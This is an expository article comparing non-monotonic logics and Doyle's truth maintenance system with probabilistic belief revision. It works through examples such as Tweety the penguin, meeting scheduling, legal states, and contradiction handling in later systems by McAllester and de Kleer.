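# Non-monotonic logic and truth maintenance compared with probabilistic belief revision

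## Conclusions that can be withdrawn

Non-monotonic logics are formal logics in which a conclusion can be withdrawn when new information arrives. Computer scientists began to build them in the 1970s to give an exact account of everyday inferences such as "Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies", which people make without hesitation and drop when they hear that Tweety is a penguin. A truth maintenance system is a computer program that does much the same job by storing the reasons for each belief and revising its beliefs when those reasons change. The name comes from a program that Jon Doyle began work on as a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described in 1979. In probability theory, a much older approach, the reasoner gives each statement a number between 0 and 1 and raises or lowers it as evidence comes in.

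Both approaches can handle the Tweety example, but they differ in what the reasoner must supply beforehand and in what happens to a conclusion after the reasoner draws it.

### Classical consequence and Tweety

In classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, a conclusion follows from some premises when it is true on every interpretation that makes all the premises true. An interpretation is any way of fixing what the words refer to and which basic statements hold. For example, "Tweety is a bird" follows from "all penguins are birds" and "Tweety is a penguin" because no interpretation makes both premises true and the conclusion false.

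Now suppose someone adds a premise. Every interpretation that makes the longer list true also makes the shorter list true, so a conclusion that was safe before is still safe. The formula for this property, which goes by the name of Monotony in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), is in essence:

If Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ φ.

An inference relation ⊢ is monotonic if, whenever Γ ⊢ φ, also Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ φ for every Δ, so adding premises never removes a conclusion. Here Γ and Δ are sets of premises, φ is a conclusion, ∪ combines the two sets, and ⊢ means "one may infer". *The Nature of Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Morgan, 2000) traces the word "monotonic" to mathematics, where it describes a function whose value never reverses direction as its input grows.

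Everyday reasoning can violate monotonicity, the rule that whatever follows from Γ also follows from Γ and Δ together. Let Γ contain "Tweety is a bird" and "birds usually fly", from which an ordinary reasoner concludes that Tweety flies. Let Δ contain "Tweety is a penguin" and "penguins do not fly". Given both sets, nobody concludes that Tweety flies, even though everything in Γ is still true. In *An Introduction to Non-Monotonic Logic*, McDermott and Doyle (1979) described their subject as logics in which new axioms can invalidate old theorems.

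People often reason with defaults, which are rules that permit a conclusion as long as nothing the reasoner knows counts against it. For example, a reasoner who knows only that Tweety is a bird can conclude by default that Tweety flies. This conclusion rests partly on an absence of information, so the reasoner may have to withdraw it on learning more. In classical logic, one could instead list the exceptions to the rule that all birds fly, such as penguins, ostriches and birds with broken wings. But the list has no obvious end, and the reasoner would have to prove that Tweety falls under none of the exceptions before concluding anything, which is hardly ever possible.

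### Adding, removing and correcting

Some changes of mind break the formula, and Morgan gives a good example. Sarah is wondering whether the mall will be crowded at ten o'clock on a Wednesday morning. Most adults are at work and most children are in school, so she concludes that it won't be. Then she remembers that it is the 15th, when pensioners get a discount, and concludes that it will be. Then she remembers a flu epidemic and an official warning to older people to avoid crowds, and returns to her first conclusion. Sarah changes her conclusion twice by adding premises, without rejecting any.

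Removing a premise can remove conclusions in any logic, including classical logic. Suppose "Tweety has feathers" follows from "all birds have feathers" and a friend's report that Tweety is a bird. If the friend then admits to having confused two pets, and Tweety is a bat, the conclusion loses its support. This is consistent with monotonicity, which guarantees only that conclusions survive when premises are added.

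A program that stores beliefs has to be able to withdraw one when an exception turns up or when the user takes back an earlier input, and this was clear early on. Sandewall (2006), in *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, recalls Lisp A, a system he developed in 1967. It had an operator named *unless* for conditions that usually fail to hold, such as "the ceiling is falling down", and it recorded the justifications of each proposition. It used the same records for both kinds of withdrawal, which may be one reason people confuse the two.

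Correcting a mistake doesn't change the premises. A student who has proved a theorem by dividing by zero withdraws it on noticing the error, but the axioms stay the same. The theorem never followed from them, so monotonicity is unaffected. In a related but subtler case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls diachronic, a reasoner draws a conclusion, keeps analysing the same information, finds a conflict, and withdraws the conclusion. This would describe someone who knew all along that Tweety was a penguin but thought first of Tweety's being a bird. Strictly, it would also describe Sarah, who *remembers* the discount and the epidemic. Morgan anticipated this objection and suggests retelling the story with a companion who tells her the facts one at a time.

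### Degrees of belief

A degree of belief is the probability a reasoner gives to a statement, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The axioms of probability require that no probability is negative, that a statement that must be true has probability 1, and that if two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

The conditional probability of h given e, written P(h | e), is the share of e's probability that falls on cases where h is true as well:

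P(h | e) = P(h and e) / P(e), provided P(e) is not 0.

Multiplying out gives P(h and e) = P(h | e) × P(e). By the same reasoning with the letters exchanged, P(h and e) = P(e | h) × P(h). Setting the two right-hand sides equal and dividing by P(e) yields Bayes' rule:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

The rule is useful because people often know how probable the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, and want to know how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence.

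The relations described so far hold among a reasoner's probabilities at one moment. Conditioning is a policy for changing those probabilities. When a reasoner learns e and nothing else, it replaces its old probability for every statement h with the old P(h | e). Morgan notes that some writers consider this the only rational way to change beliefs and that others disagree. The probability axioms do not settle the dispute because they contain nothing about time.

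### Tweety in counts

Suppose an island has 1,000 birds, of which 950 fly. Twenty of the birds are penguins, and no penguin flies, so 30 of the other 980 birds don't fly either.

| | Fly | Do not fly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Other birds | 950 | 30 | 980 |
| All birds | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

A reasoner who knows only that Tweety is one of these birds, with no reason to think one more likely than another, gives "Tweety flies" a probability of 950/1,000, or 0.95. On learning that Tweety is a penguin, the reasoner conditions on that fact, and the probability falls to 0/20, or 0. The default reasoner at first believes outright that Tweety flies, then drops that belief. Since no penguin on the island flies, both reasoners can also conclude that Tweety does not fly.

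If Tweety turns out *not* to be a penguin, the probability that it flies rises from 0.95 to 950/980, about 0.97. The default reasoner already believed that Tweety flies, and that belief cannot get stronger. If instead someone sees that Tweety cannot fly, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is a penguin. All penguins are flightless, 2 per cent of the birds are penguins and 5 per cent are flightless, so the probability is 1 × 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4. This matches the table, where 20 of the 50 flightless birds are penguins. The same set of numbers supports inference in both directions, whereas the default "birds usually fly" doesn't indicate what to conclude about a bird that does not.

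The probability that the bird flies can fall from 0.95 to 0 only because penguins are rare. The original 0.95 is an average of the two possible later values, each weighted by its probability: 0.02 × 0 for a penguin plus 0.98 × (950/980) for any other bird. In general, if h has probability 0.95, any evidence that would rule h out must have had a prior probability of at most 0.05. The default "birds usually fly" sets no limit on how many kinds of exception a designer may add.

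### Where the change takes place

Probability theory is monotonic as mathematics, because adding an axiom never removes a theorem. Given the table, "P(flies | bird) = 0.95" is a theorem, and it remains one after Tweety turns out to be a penguin. "P(flies | bird and penguin) = 0" is also a theorem, and the two are compatible. The value of P(h | e) can still fall as evidence is added to e, but only if it starts below 1. If P(h | e) is exactly 1, the cases in which e holds and h fails have probability 0, so no further evidence that has positive probability given e can change the value.

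Non-monotonic behaviour appears when someone draws unqualified conclusions from probabilities. Morgan considers the rule that, when gains and losses are modest and comparable, it is reasonable to act as if a statement were true whenever its probability on the evidence is above 0.5. Under that rule, we accept "Tweety flies" when its probability is 0.95 and withdraw it when further evidence lowers the probability to 0, although the calculation uses only ordinary monotonic mathematics.

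Morgan goes further and argues that a rational non-monotonic logic is impossible. The argument starts with any collection of belief states that we are willing to call rational. A conclusion follows from some premises when every state in the collection ranks the conclusion at least as acceptable as the premises taken together. A longer list of premises makes more claims about the world, so it can never rank above a shorter list that it contains. Any conclusion that ranks at least as high as the shorter list therefore ranks at least as high as the longer one, so the relation is monotonic whichever collection we chose.

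The proof is correct, but it is a weak argument against default reasoning because no default conclusion passes the test to begin with. "Tweety flies", at 0.95, ranks below "Tweety is a bird", of which the reasoner is certain. Defenders of non-monotonic logic openly concede this, having given up the demand that true premises guarantee true conclusions. They aim instead at conclusions that hold plausibly or in typical cases.

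Instead of a new logic, Morgan proposes keeping classical logic and changing the set of situations to which the reasoner applies it. A reasoner told that Tweety is a bird considers only situations in which Tweety flies, then selects a different set on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Morgan accepts that this approach also violates the formula for monotonicity. The disagreement is about whether choosing the situations belongs to logic. Morgan thinks the choice rests on empirical assumptions, which people ought to state and test like any others. Twenty years earlier, Israel (1980) had made a related charge in *What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic?*, arguing that the motivation for non-monotonic logic confused questions about proof with questions about knowledge and belief. The charge has some merit, but a designer who wants a machine to revise its conclusions sensibly still has to specify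 how the situations change, and this is equally hard whether the specification is called logic or epistemology.

### Why artificial intelligence needed it

AI designers ran into the problem well before they had a name for it. In 1958, John McCarthy proposed that intelligent programs should represent their knowledge in formal logic. By the early 1970s, he was in a loud dispute with a group at MIT who preferred to build knowledge into procedures.

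In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), Minsky criticized logic for being monotonic: "Each added axiom means more theorems, none can disappear." If a program draws silly conclusions, adding axioms about relevance won't stop it, because it will still draw those conclusions and will also produce statements that they are irrelevant. He also pointed out that someone crossing a road cannot be expected to prove that no car is coming. Planner, a programming language from Carl Hewitt at MIT, let a program try to prove that a car *is* coming and go ahead if the attempt failed.

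Minsky also objected to numbers. He allowed that magnitudes and probabilities might be useful for immediate decisions, but held that they were a dead end for further thought: "A Number cannot reflect the considerations that formed it." On the island, the figure is 0.95 whether the other 50 birds are penguins or have broken wings. A probabilist can reply that the reasoner has the whole table, not just that figure, but this is true only if somebody has filled in the table. Morgan, who is sympathetic to probability, grants that people can seldom do so.

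The frame problem made it somewhat urgent to find a logic whose conclusions can be withdrawn. An action changes a few things and leaves nearly everything else alone, but a system working in classical logic has to derive each thing that stays the same. If a robot looks up a telephone number, it needs an axiom to establish that it still has a telephone afterwards. With 100 actions and 200 facts, there could be as many as 20,000 such axioms. According to Sandewall, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes drew attention to the problem in a 1969 article. In 1971 Sandewall proposed to cover all these cases with a single rule, under which an object keeps a property after an action unless one can prove that the action ended it. The rule is compact because it relies on a failure to prove something, which also makes it non-monotonic.

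None of this was yet a logic that its critics would accept. At a conference in 1975, Ivan Kramosil argued that nobody could give such rules a meaningful semantics, that is, a precise account of what makes their conclusions correct. According to Sandewall, later work proved Kramosil wrong. Much of that work appeared in April 1980 in a special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The issue's contents, listed in dblp's *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 13*, include three formal systems. McCarthy contributed circumscription, a way of assuming that the only objects of a given kind are those whose existence the known facts require. In a puzzle about ferrying people across a river, it lets the solver assume that there is no bridge. Raymond Reiter contributed a logic of default rules, and Drew McDermott and Doyle contributed a non-monotonic logic. Sandewall writes that only McDermott and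 Doyle's article discussed in any depth how its logic related to a working program, which Doyle had written before the logic was developed.

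## Justifications in Doyle's truth maintenance system

Doyle's 1979 article, *A Truth Maintenance System*, starts from the thesis that an attitude such as a belief, a desire or an intention is rational if there is an acceptable reason for holding it, and that rational thought is the process of finding such reasons. A program that follows this thesis has to store the reason for each belief along with the belief itself, because otherwise it cannot tell which beliefs to drop when a reason fails. Doyle deliberately left truth out of the account. The program cannot compare its beliefs with the world, but it can check whether each one still has a reason.

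The reasons for a belief are usually other beliefs, which need reasons of their own, so the chain has to stop somewhere. Some chains stop at premises, which the user supplies. But a program with incomplete information also has to guess, so Doyle let a reason rest partly on the absence of a belief. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977), a one-page summary of the work, lists three possible grounds for a belief: other beliefs, a conditional proof, and the lack of belief in something.

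The programming language Planner already let a program go ahead with a conclusion when it failed to prove an objection. Doyle (1978) makes this comparison in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* and explains that his system also undoes the conclusion, and everything that depends on it, if a proof of the objection turns up later.

### Nodes and their two lists

The truth maintenance system, or TMS, was one part of a larger reasoning program. The other part, the problem solver, held the knowledge of some subject, such as electronic circuits, and drew the inferences. It reported each inference to the TMS, which stored it and worked out which beliefs to hold. The TMS had no knowledge of the subject and treated a statement like "Tweety flies" as a token with no internal structure. In *Truth Maintenance*, McAllester (1990) reviewed twelve years of later systems and judged that the lasting idea was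 this separate module for beliefs, more than any particular mechanism inside it. Most of the later algorithms and practical applications in the survey did not use reasons that depend on the absence of a belief, the feature that makes Doyle's system a rival to probability.

In Doyle's TMS, a node represents a possible belief, and a justification is a recorded reason for a node. A node is in if it has a valid, non-circular justification and out if it has none. The basic form, the support-list justification, has an in-list of nodes, an out-list of nodes, and a consequent, which is the node it supports. It is valid when every node on its in-list is in and every node on its out-list is out.

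These two lists cover several kinds of reason:

- If both lists are empty, the justification is always valid, and its consequent is a premise.
- If only the out-list is empty, the justification is an ordinary step of deduction, and it is monotonic.
- If there is anything on the out-list, the justification is non-monotonic. A node that currently rests on such a justification is an assumption.

The problem solver could give "Tweety flies" a default justification with "Tweety is a bird" on the in-list and "Tweety does not fly" on the out-list. It would also give "Tweety does not fly" a justification with "Tweety is a penguin" on the in-list. While Tweety is known only to be a bird, "Tweety flies" is in, as an assumption. Once "Tweety is a penguin" comes in, "Tweety does not fly" also comes in, and the default justification for "Tweety flies" is no longer valid.

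A node may have many justifications but needs only one valid one to be in. The TMS selects a valid justification as the node's current support and keeps the others. For example, if a friend reports seeing Tweety fly, the problem solver can enter the report as a second, unconditional justification for "Tweety flies". The node is already in, so the TMS stores the new justification and changes nothing else. When the news about penguins arrives, the default fails and the friend's report becomes the support. "Tweety flies" stays in but is no longer an assumption.

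Johan de Kleer, who built a rival system, objected to such shifts in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986). He wrote that whether a node counts as an assumption depends on which justification supports it at the time, which is awkward for a problem solver that often refers to its assumptions.

### A statement and its negation

At the end of that story "Tweety flies" and "Tweety does not fly" are both in. The TMS permits this because it gives a statement and its negation separate nodes, with no connection between them except the justifications that the problem solver supplies. For any statement there are four possible states:

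| Statement | Negation | What the reasons support |
|---|---|---|
| in | out | the statement |
| out | in | its negation |
| out | out | neither |
| in | in | both |

If a statement and its negation shared a single node, the program would have to treat the lack of a reason for the statement as a reason against it. With separate nodes, both can be out, as when the program has no information about Tweety. Out does not mean false, because in Doyle's 1978 account, in and out describe whether there are reasons for a belief, not whether the belief is true.

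The last two rows have no exact counterpart in degrees of belief. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, so a reasoner who knows nothing about Tweety still has to divide that 1 between flying and not flying, and strong evidence on both sides has to be combined into a single number. The TMS avoids these constraints, but it cannot record that one side has a much better case, because a node is either in or out, however many good reasons support it.

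Doyle's truth maintenance system (TMS) keeps beliefs in line with their reasons. Many readers have assumed that it also keeps beliefs consistent, but Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, says this misrepresents the program. The TMS responds to a contradiction only if the problem solver has marked a node as one, in which case a separate procedure runs when that node comes in. Doyle had already conceded in his 1979 article that "truth maintenance" was probably a misnomer, and in *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance* (1983) he offered "reason maintenance" as a less deceptive name.

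### A meeting on Wednesday

In one example from Doyle's 1979 article, a scheduling program assumes that a meeting is on Wednesday because it has no reason to think otherwise. A rule sets the time of Wednesday meetings, say at two o'clock, so the program concludes that the meeting is at that time. Then another rule excludes Wednesday. The node "the meeting is not on Wednesday" comes in, so the assumption and the conclusion about the time both go out.

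To see what happens if the objection lapses, suppose the rule against Wednesdays results from building work and holds unless the work has finished. In the table, the announcement gives the rule its justification in the second stage, and the third stage adds the premise that the work has finished.

| Node | In-list | Out-list | At first | Rule announced | Work finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting is on Wednesday | none | The meeting is not on Wednesday | in | out | in |
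| Wednesday meetings are at two | none | none | in | in | in |
| The meeting is at two | The meeting is on Wednesday; Wednesday meetings are at two | none | in | out | in |
| There are no Wednesday meetings | none | The building work has finished | out | in | out |
| The meeting is not on Wednesday | There are no Wednesday meetings | none | out | in | out |
| The building work has finished | none | none | out | out | in |

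The two o'clock time went out because it lost its only justification, and no argument against it was needed. At that stage the program would have had no belief about when the meeting was. In the last column, the day and the time come back without the problem solver having to derive them again. The system had kept both justifications, and they became valid again once the objection no longer held.

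Doyle called this way of withdrawing a belief reasoned retraction. To retract an assumption, the problem solver leaves its justification in place and supplies a reason to believe some node on the justification's out-list. The retraction lasts exactly as long as that reason holds. If the problem solver had deleted the belief about Wednesday instead, it would have had to detect that the objection was gone and redo the reasoning.

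*Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective* (Beck, 2017) points out that out-lists can also be used to cancel any justification. Each justification gets its own new node in its out-list, meaning in effect "withdrawn", and making that node a premise disables the justification. Beck doesn't recommend this, because restoring a justification means adding a new copy of it with another new node, so the store grows each time a justification is withdrawn or restored. Beck's version of the program removes justifications directly.

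A probabilistic reasoner can produce the same three columns by starting with a joint distribution over the day, the time, the rule and the building work, and conditioning on each piece of news as it arrives. It must condition on the announcement, never on "the meeting is not on Wednesday", because conditioning on that statement would fix its probability at 1 for good. A TMS user does not have to specify a joint distribution, but must write a suitable out-list for each assumption.

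### Choosing among several options

Out-lists are harder to write when there are more than two options, and Doyle's 1978 memo gives several patterns for this case. If the possible days are known in advance, the default day's out-list can contain all the other days, so that a reason for any of them displaces the default. If there are too many options to list, as with numbers, the default's out-list contains only the default's negation. Each alternative then supplies a reason for that negation, so the problem solver can add alternatives as it discovers them.

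Another pattern ranks the options. The program assumes Monday unless there is a reason against it. It assumes Tuesday if there is a reason against Monday and none against Tuesday, and Wednesday if there is a reason against Tuesday and none against Wednesday. This works as long as rejections are permanent. Suppose that Monday and Tuesday are both ruled out, so the program assumes Wednesday, and then the objection to Monday lapses. Monday comes back, but Wednesday also stays in, because its justification doesn't depend on whether Monday is ruled out. The program now assumes two days for one meeting, and the TMS accepts both because each has a valid justification. For options that may return, Doyle gives a more elaborate structure, with extra nodes to record which options are possible, which have been ruled out and which the program has passed over.

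A weakness of the approach is that the TMS applies the problem solver's justifications exactly as written and has no independent standard for detecting bad ones.

### Beliefs that hold each other up

An algebra example from the 1978 memo shows why a reason has to be non-circular. The example has three nodes, "x + y = 4", "x = 1" and "y = 3". The problem solver first derives y = 3 from the equation and x = 1. Later it gets y = 3 from another source, so it can also derive x = 1 from the equation and y = 3, and it records that inference too. The nodes "x = 1" and "y = 3" now each have a justification that depends on the other.

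Now suppose the original reason for x = 1 fails, and then the independent reason for y = 3 fails as well. If the program checked only whether each node had a justification with the right nodes in and out, both nodes would pass. Each would be in because the other was, even though the equation alone supports neither value.

The TMS therefore requires each believed node to have well-founded support, meaning an argument that starts from premises, or from the absence of certain beliefs, and reaches the node without passing through it. Neither x = 1 nor y = 3 still has such an argument, so both go out. Loops like this are common, appearing whenever two statements are equivalent or several quantities constrain one another. They are harmless because all their nodes can be out without violating any justification.

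### How the program updates its beliefs

When the problem solver adds a justification, the TMS first checks whether the consequent is already in or the justification is currently invalid. In either case, it stores the justification and stops. Otherwise it has to revise its beliefs. Doyle's article describes the steps for this in prose. Beck turned them into explicit algorithms and worked through a set of seven abstract rules, which are easier to follow with a story attached.

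Ann is coming to a meeting unless she is ill. She and Bob share a car, so if either of them comes, the other does. If Ann doesn't come, there will be a video call. The organiser needs a screen if there is a video call, and also if Bob comes, because he has slides. At first there is no reason to think Ann is ill, so the beliefs that Ann is coming, that Bob is coming and that a screen is needed are in, and the belief that there will be a video call is out. Then the organiser learns that Ann is ill.

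1. The program collects every node whose present status depends, directly or through other nodes, on the one that has changed. Ann was in because her illness was out, Bob was in because of Ann, the screen was in because of Bob, and the call was out because of Ann. Together with the illness itself, that makes five nodes.
2. It clears the status of all five, so that each is neither in nor out.
3. It rebuilds whatever it can with certainty. The illness goes in, as a premise. Nothing else follows yet, since Ann's node is waiting for Bob's, Bob's for Ann's, the call for Ann's, and the screen for the call and Bob's.
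4. It settles the rest by treating unsettled nodes as out for the time being. Bob's only reason depends on Ann, who is not in, so he goes out. Ann goes out too. The call now has a valid justification and goes in, and so does the screen.

Clearing the nodes in the second step prevents the nodes for Ann and Bob from supporting each other, as the two values did in the algebra example. The screen node is in both before and after the news, but its support changes from Bob's slides to the video call.

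The last step relies on a guess, which can be wrong. If the program reaches the screen after labelling Bob out but before examining the call, it treats the call as out and labels the screen out too. When it then labels the call in, the screen's status is based on a mistake, so the program clears both nodes and tries again. If it starts with the screen again, it makes the same mistake, and Beck shows that this can repeat forever even though a good answer exists. Shuffling the order of the nodes at each attempt breaks the loop.

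### A choice of answers, and no answer

Other loops pass through out-lists and are harder to deal with. The 1979 article gives the pair "to be" and "not to be", each with a justification that has an empty in-list and the other on its out-list. They cannot both be out, because each would then have a valid justification, and they cannot both be in, because neither would. So exactly one is in, but the justifications do not determine which.

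In practice, the answer depends on the order in which the justifications arrive. If "to be" gets its justification first, it comes in. When the justification for "not to be" arrives, it is not valid, so the program stores it and changes nothing. If the order is reversed, "not to be" comes in and "to be" stays out. Conditioning on two pieces of evidence gives the same probabilities in either order, but only because the prior probabilities determine how much weight each piece carries, information the TMS does not have.

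De Kleer objected that Doyle's program held only one of the possible answers at a time. Someone diagnosing a faulty circuit, for example, often wants to compare two explanations, and switching Doyle's system from one to the other was clumsy.

Finally, a node may have a justification with itself on the out-list and nothing on the in-list. If the node is out, the justification is valid and the node must be in. If it is in, the justification is invalid and the node must be out, so no assignment works. Doyle's program could not recognise this and looped. The same happens with any cycle of justifications that passes through an odd number of out-lists. For instance, suppose A holds unless B does, and B follows from A. If B is out, A comes in and brings B in with it, which removes the reason for A.

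Doyle regarded these loops as bugs in the problem solver's knowledge. According to the 1978 memo, the usual cause was that someone had confused in and out with true and false. A programmer who wants to assume a statement by default puts the statement itself on the out-list, where its negation belongs. This diagnosis is fair for a one-node loop but less helpful for a long loop whose justifications are all individually sensible, and de Kleer notes that detecting such loops takes a lot of computation.

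### Legal states

The description so far has been of a procedure, and a procedure that sometimes fails to stop is a poor definition of the right answer. In the 1992 article Doyle gives a definition that does not depend on how the program works. Write each justification as (I, O, c), where I is the in-list, O is the out-list and c is the consequent. Let R be the set of justifications and N the set of nodes that are in. The pair (N, R) is a legal state if it meets two conditions:

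1. For every justification (I, O, c) in R, if all of I is in N and none of O is in N, then c is in N.
2. Every node n in N has a finite argument, that is, a sequence of nodes ending with n. Each node in the sequence is the consequent of some justification in R whose in-list nodes all come earlier in the sequence and whose out-list nodes are all absent from N.

The first condition requires the program to draw every conclusion that its reasons support. The second excludes any node without well-founded support. In-list nodes must come earlier in the argument, while out-list nodes must be absent from the finished set. The program therefore can't just start from the premises and keep adding consequences, because a node added later may invalidate an earlier step.

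Small sets of justifications show the range of outcomes, with {} for an empty list:

| Justifications | Legal sets of in nodes |
|---|---|
| ({}, {}, α) | {α} |
| ({α}, {}, β) and ({β}, {}, α) | {} |
| ({}, {β}, α) and ({}, {α}, β) | {α}, and also {β} |
| ({}, {α}, α) | none |

The second row is the bare loop from the algebra example, the third is "to be" and "not to be", and the last is the node that depends on its own absence. Doyle's example of a set with no legal state, ({α}, {α}, α), looks like a misprint. Because α is on both the in-list and the out-list, the justification is never valid, so having every node out is legal.

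One consequence, which Doyle had stated in 1983, is that no legal state for a given set of justifications can strictly contain another. Suppose a legal state N were contained in a larger legal state M. Every node in M has an argument whose out-list nodes are absent from M, and therefore also from N. Applying the first condition at each step of the argument then puts each of its nodes into N. So every node in M is also in N, and the two states are the same. When a set of justifications permits two legal states, each contains a node that the other lacks, so the program cannot be more cautious by choosing a state contained in the other.

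When the justifications allow more than one legal state after an update, Doyle's principle is to change as little as possible. The program should pick a state such that no other legal state changes only some of the same nodes. Doyle's program only approximated this, because nobody knew how to compute it quickly.

Doyle also showed in 1983 that checking whether a proposed state is legal takes at most time proportional to the cube of the number of elements, but he did not know whether one could always find a legal state quickly. As Beck recounts, Charles Elkan showed in 1990 that deciding whether a legal state exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The problem remains NP-complete when the program already has a legal state and adds a single justification. The difficulty comes from the out-lists, since with monotonic justifications alone the program can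 build a legal state step by step.

Elkan also showed that legal states are the same as answer sets, the solutions in answer set programming. In this later style of programming, one writes rules with exceptions and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that satisfy them. Doyle's definition has thus outlasted his original program, and researchers still use his updating procedure too. Beck and two colleagues built it into Ticker, a system that revises its conclusions as new data stream in.

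### Discharging a hypothesis

Doyle's other type of justification records a conditional proof. In ordinary logic, one can assume a statement, derive another from it, and conclude "if the first, then the second". This conclusion does not depend on the assumption, and logicians say that the proof has discharged the assumption.

In the meeting example, the program assumes Wednesday and derives two o'clock. A conditional proof can then support the node "if the meeting is on Wednesday, it is at two". This node depends on the rule about Wednesday meetings but not on the Wednesday assumption, so it stays in when that assumption goes out. A conditional-proof justification has a consequent, a list of hypotheses that must be in and a list of hypotheses that must be out. It is valid if the consequent would be in whenever the hypotheses had those statuses. This is difficult to check when they currently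 have different statuses, and Doyle admitted in 1983 that the program relied on an approximation.

The TMS needed these records mostly to keep track of sets of assumptions that had led to contradictions. The conclusion that a set was inconsistent had to remain valid after the program gave up one of the assumptions, so its justification could not depend on any of them.

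## Contradictions and the choice of what to give up

A nogood is a set of assumptions that a program cannot hold all at once, but it does not specify which to give up. Doyle's TMS chose by dependency-directed backtracking, which follows the recorded reasons back from a contradiction to the assumptions behind it. De Kleer credits the technique to Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman, who used it in 1977 in a program for analysing electronic circuits.

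A cruder method is to undo the latest guess, whether or not it caused the contradiction. De Kleer uses a small puzzle to show how much work this wastes. Three unknowns, x, y and z, can each be 0 or 1. A program must compute a huge factorial from each, and the result for y must differ from the results for x and z. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 factorials, and always undoing the latest guess takes 14. A program that keeps the results for each unknown and records which guesses caused each clash computes only six, one for each value of each unknown. When x clashes with y, for instance, it doesn't try another z.

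### From a contradiction to a culprit

Doyle's procedure starts when a node that the problem solver has marked as a contradiction comes in.

1. The TMS traces the contradiction's current support back to its maximal assumptions, meaning those on which no other assumption in the same argument depends.
2. It creates a nogood node for this set, which rests on a conditional proof.
3. It picks one assumption as the culprit, and picks one node on the culprit's out-list as the denial. It then gives the denial a justification. The in-list contains the nogood and all the other assumptions in the set, and the out-list contains the rest of the culprit's out-list.

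When the denial comes in, the culprit goes out and the contradiction loses that support. If another argument still supports the contradiction, the TMS repeats the process. Stopping at the maximal assumptions tends to limit how many beliefs are lost, because giving up a deeper assumption would also remove the beliefs that depend on it.

In an example from the 1979 article, a program is trying to schedule a meeting for 10 a.m. in room 813. The assumption about the time has "the meeting is not at ten" on its out-list, and the assumption about the room has "the meeting is in room 801" on its out-list. Both assumptions are in. When the program finds that an earlier booking rules out this combination, the problem solver creates a contradiction node with both assumptions on its in-list.

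The TMS traces the contradiction to the two assumptions and records them as a nogood. Suppose it picks the room assumption as the culprit. The only available denial is room 801, so the TMS justifies room 801 with the nogood and "the meeting is at ten". Room 801 comes in and room 813 goes out.

Another rule then excludes room 801, and the problem solver creates a second contradiction, which depends on that room. Room 801 is not an assumption, because the justification it has just received has an empty out-list. The trace therefore passes through it and finds a single assumption, that the meeting is at ten. The second nogood contains only that assumption, and the TMS uses it to justify "the meeting is not at ten". Room 801 loses its support, and room 813 becomes the choice again.

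| Node | At first | After the booking clash | After the rule against 801 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting is at ten | in | in | out |
| The meeting is not at ten | out | out | in |
| The meeting is in room 813 | in | out | in |
| The meeting is in room 801 | out | in | out |

The program ends up with a room but no time, and needs another rule to supply one. If it had first chosen to give up the time, it would have reached the same beliefs in one step, and the rule against room 801 would have changed nothing. Without that rule, the two choices lead to different meetings, one at ten in room 801 and the other at a different time in room 813. Doyle's program chose at random. He called this blind search and thought it inadequate for all but the simplest problems, because a reasoner usually needs some guidance about which belief to revise. Later theories of belief revision supply this guidance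 with an entrenchment ordering, which ranks beliefs by how reluctantly the reasoner gives them up.

Choosing at random what to give up can also fail to resolve the contradiction. *A Beginner's Guide to Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Mason, 1992), a primer written at NASA, warns that the program may derive the contradiction again and have to repeat the whole process.

The procedure also responds only to marked contradictions, so the program would book two meetings into one room if nobody had written a rule against it. It never gives up a premise, so if the trace finds no assumptions, the TMS reports a contradiction that it cannot analyse and stops. A user who has entered a false fact as a premise has to find and withdraw it.

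### Clauses in place of one-way reasons

David McAllester, then an undergraduate at MIT, designed a system that closed the first gap and narrowed the second. He introduced it in *A Three Valued Truth Maintenance System* (1978) and developed it in *An Outlook on Truth Maintenance* (1980). It later became known as the logic-based TMS. It uses a single node for a statement and its negation, labeled true, false or unknown, and stores the problem solver's knowledge as clauses. A clause is a list of statements or negated statements, at least one of which must be true.

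The University of Washington's *LTMS*, a set of course notes, turns "If it rains and I have an umbrella, I stay dry" into the clause "no rain, or no umbrella, or dry". The program uses this clause to derive that I am dry if it rains and I have an umbrella, and that I had no umbrella if it rains and I am wet. A justification in Doyle's system supports only its own consequent, so the problem solver would have to supply the second inference separately.

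The program propagates labels. When the existing labels and a single clause determine the label of another node, the program assigns that label and records the clause as the reason. A contradiction arises when the labels violate a clause, so nobody has to mark one in advance. As McAllester explains in his survey, the recorded reasons form a tree that leads back to particular premises, so the program can attribute the contradiction to those premises alone.

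When a contradiction arises, a truth maintenance system has to choose which belief to give up. McAllester's *Reasoning Utility Package User's Manual* (1982) describes a controller that retracts "assumptions" before "solid facts". This ranking is very coarse but better than a random pick, and the user decides which entries go in which class.

Propagation doesn't find every consequence. Suppose the match is off if it rains and also off if it doesn't. The match must then be off, but neither clause establishes this alone, so the label stays unknown until the program receives a value for rain. In exchange, the running time of propagation grows only in proportion to the total size of the clauses.

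### Keeping rival views side by side

Doyle's and McAllester's systems each hold one set of beliefs at a time, so a contradiction forces a choice of what to give up. De Kleer thought this overzealous. He argued that if A and B contradict each other, a program should avoid conclusions that depend on both, but it can still usefully explore the consequences of each.

His assumption-based system of 1986 therefore stores a label with each node. The label lists the minimal sets of assumptions from which the node follows, which he called environments. An assumption here is a decision to assume something, which the problem solver declares explicitly.

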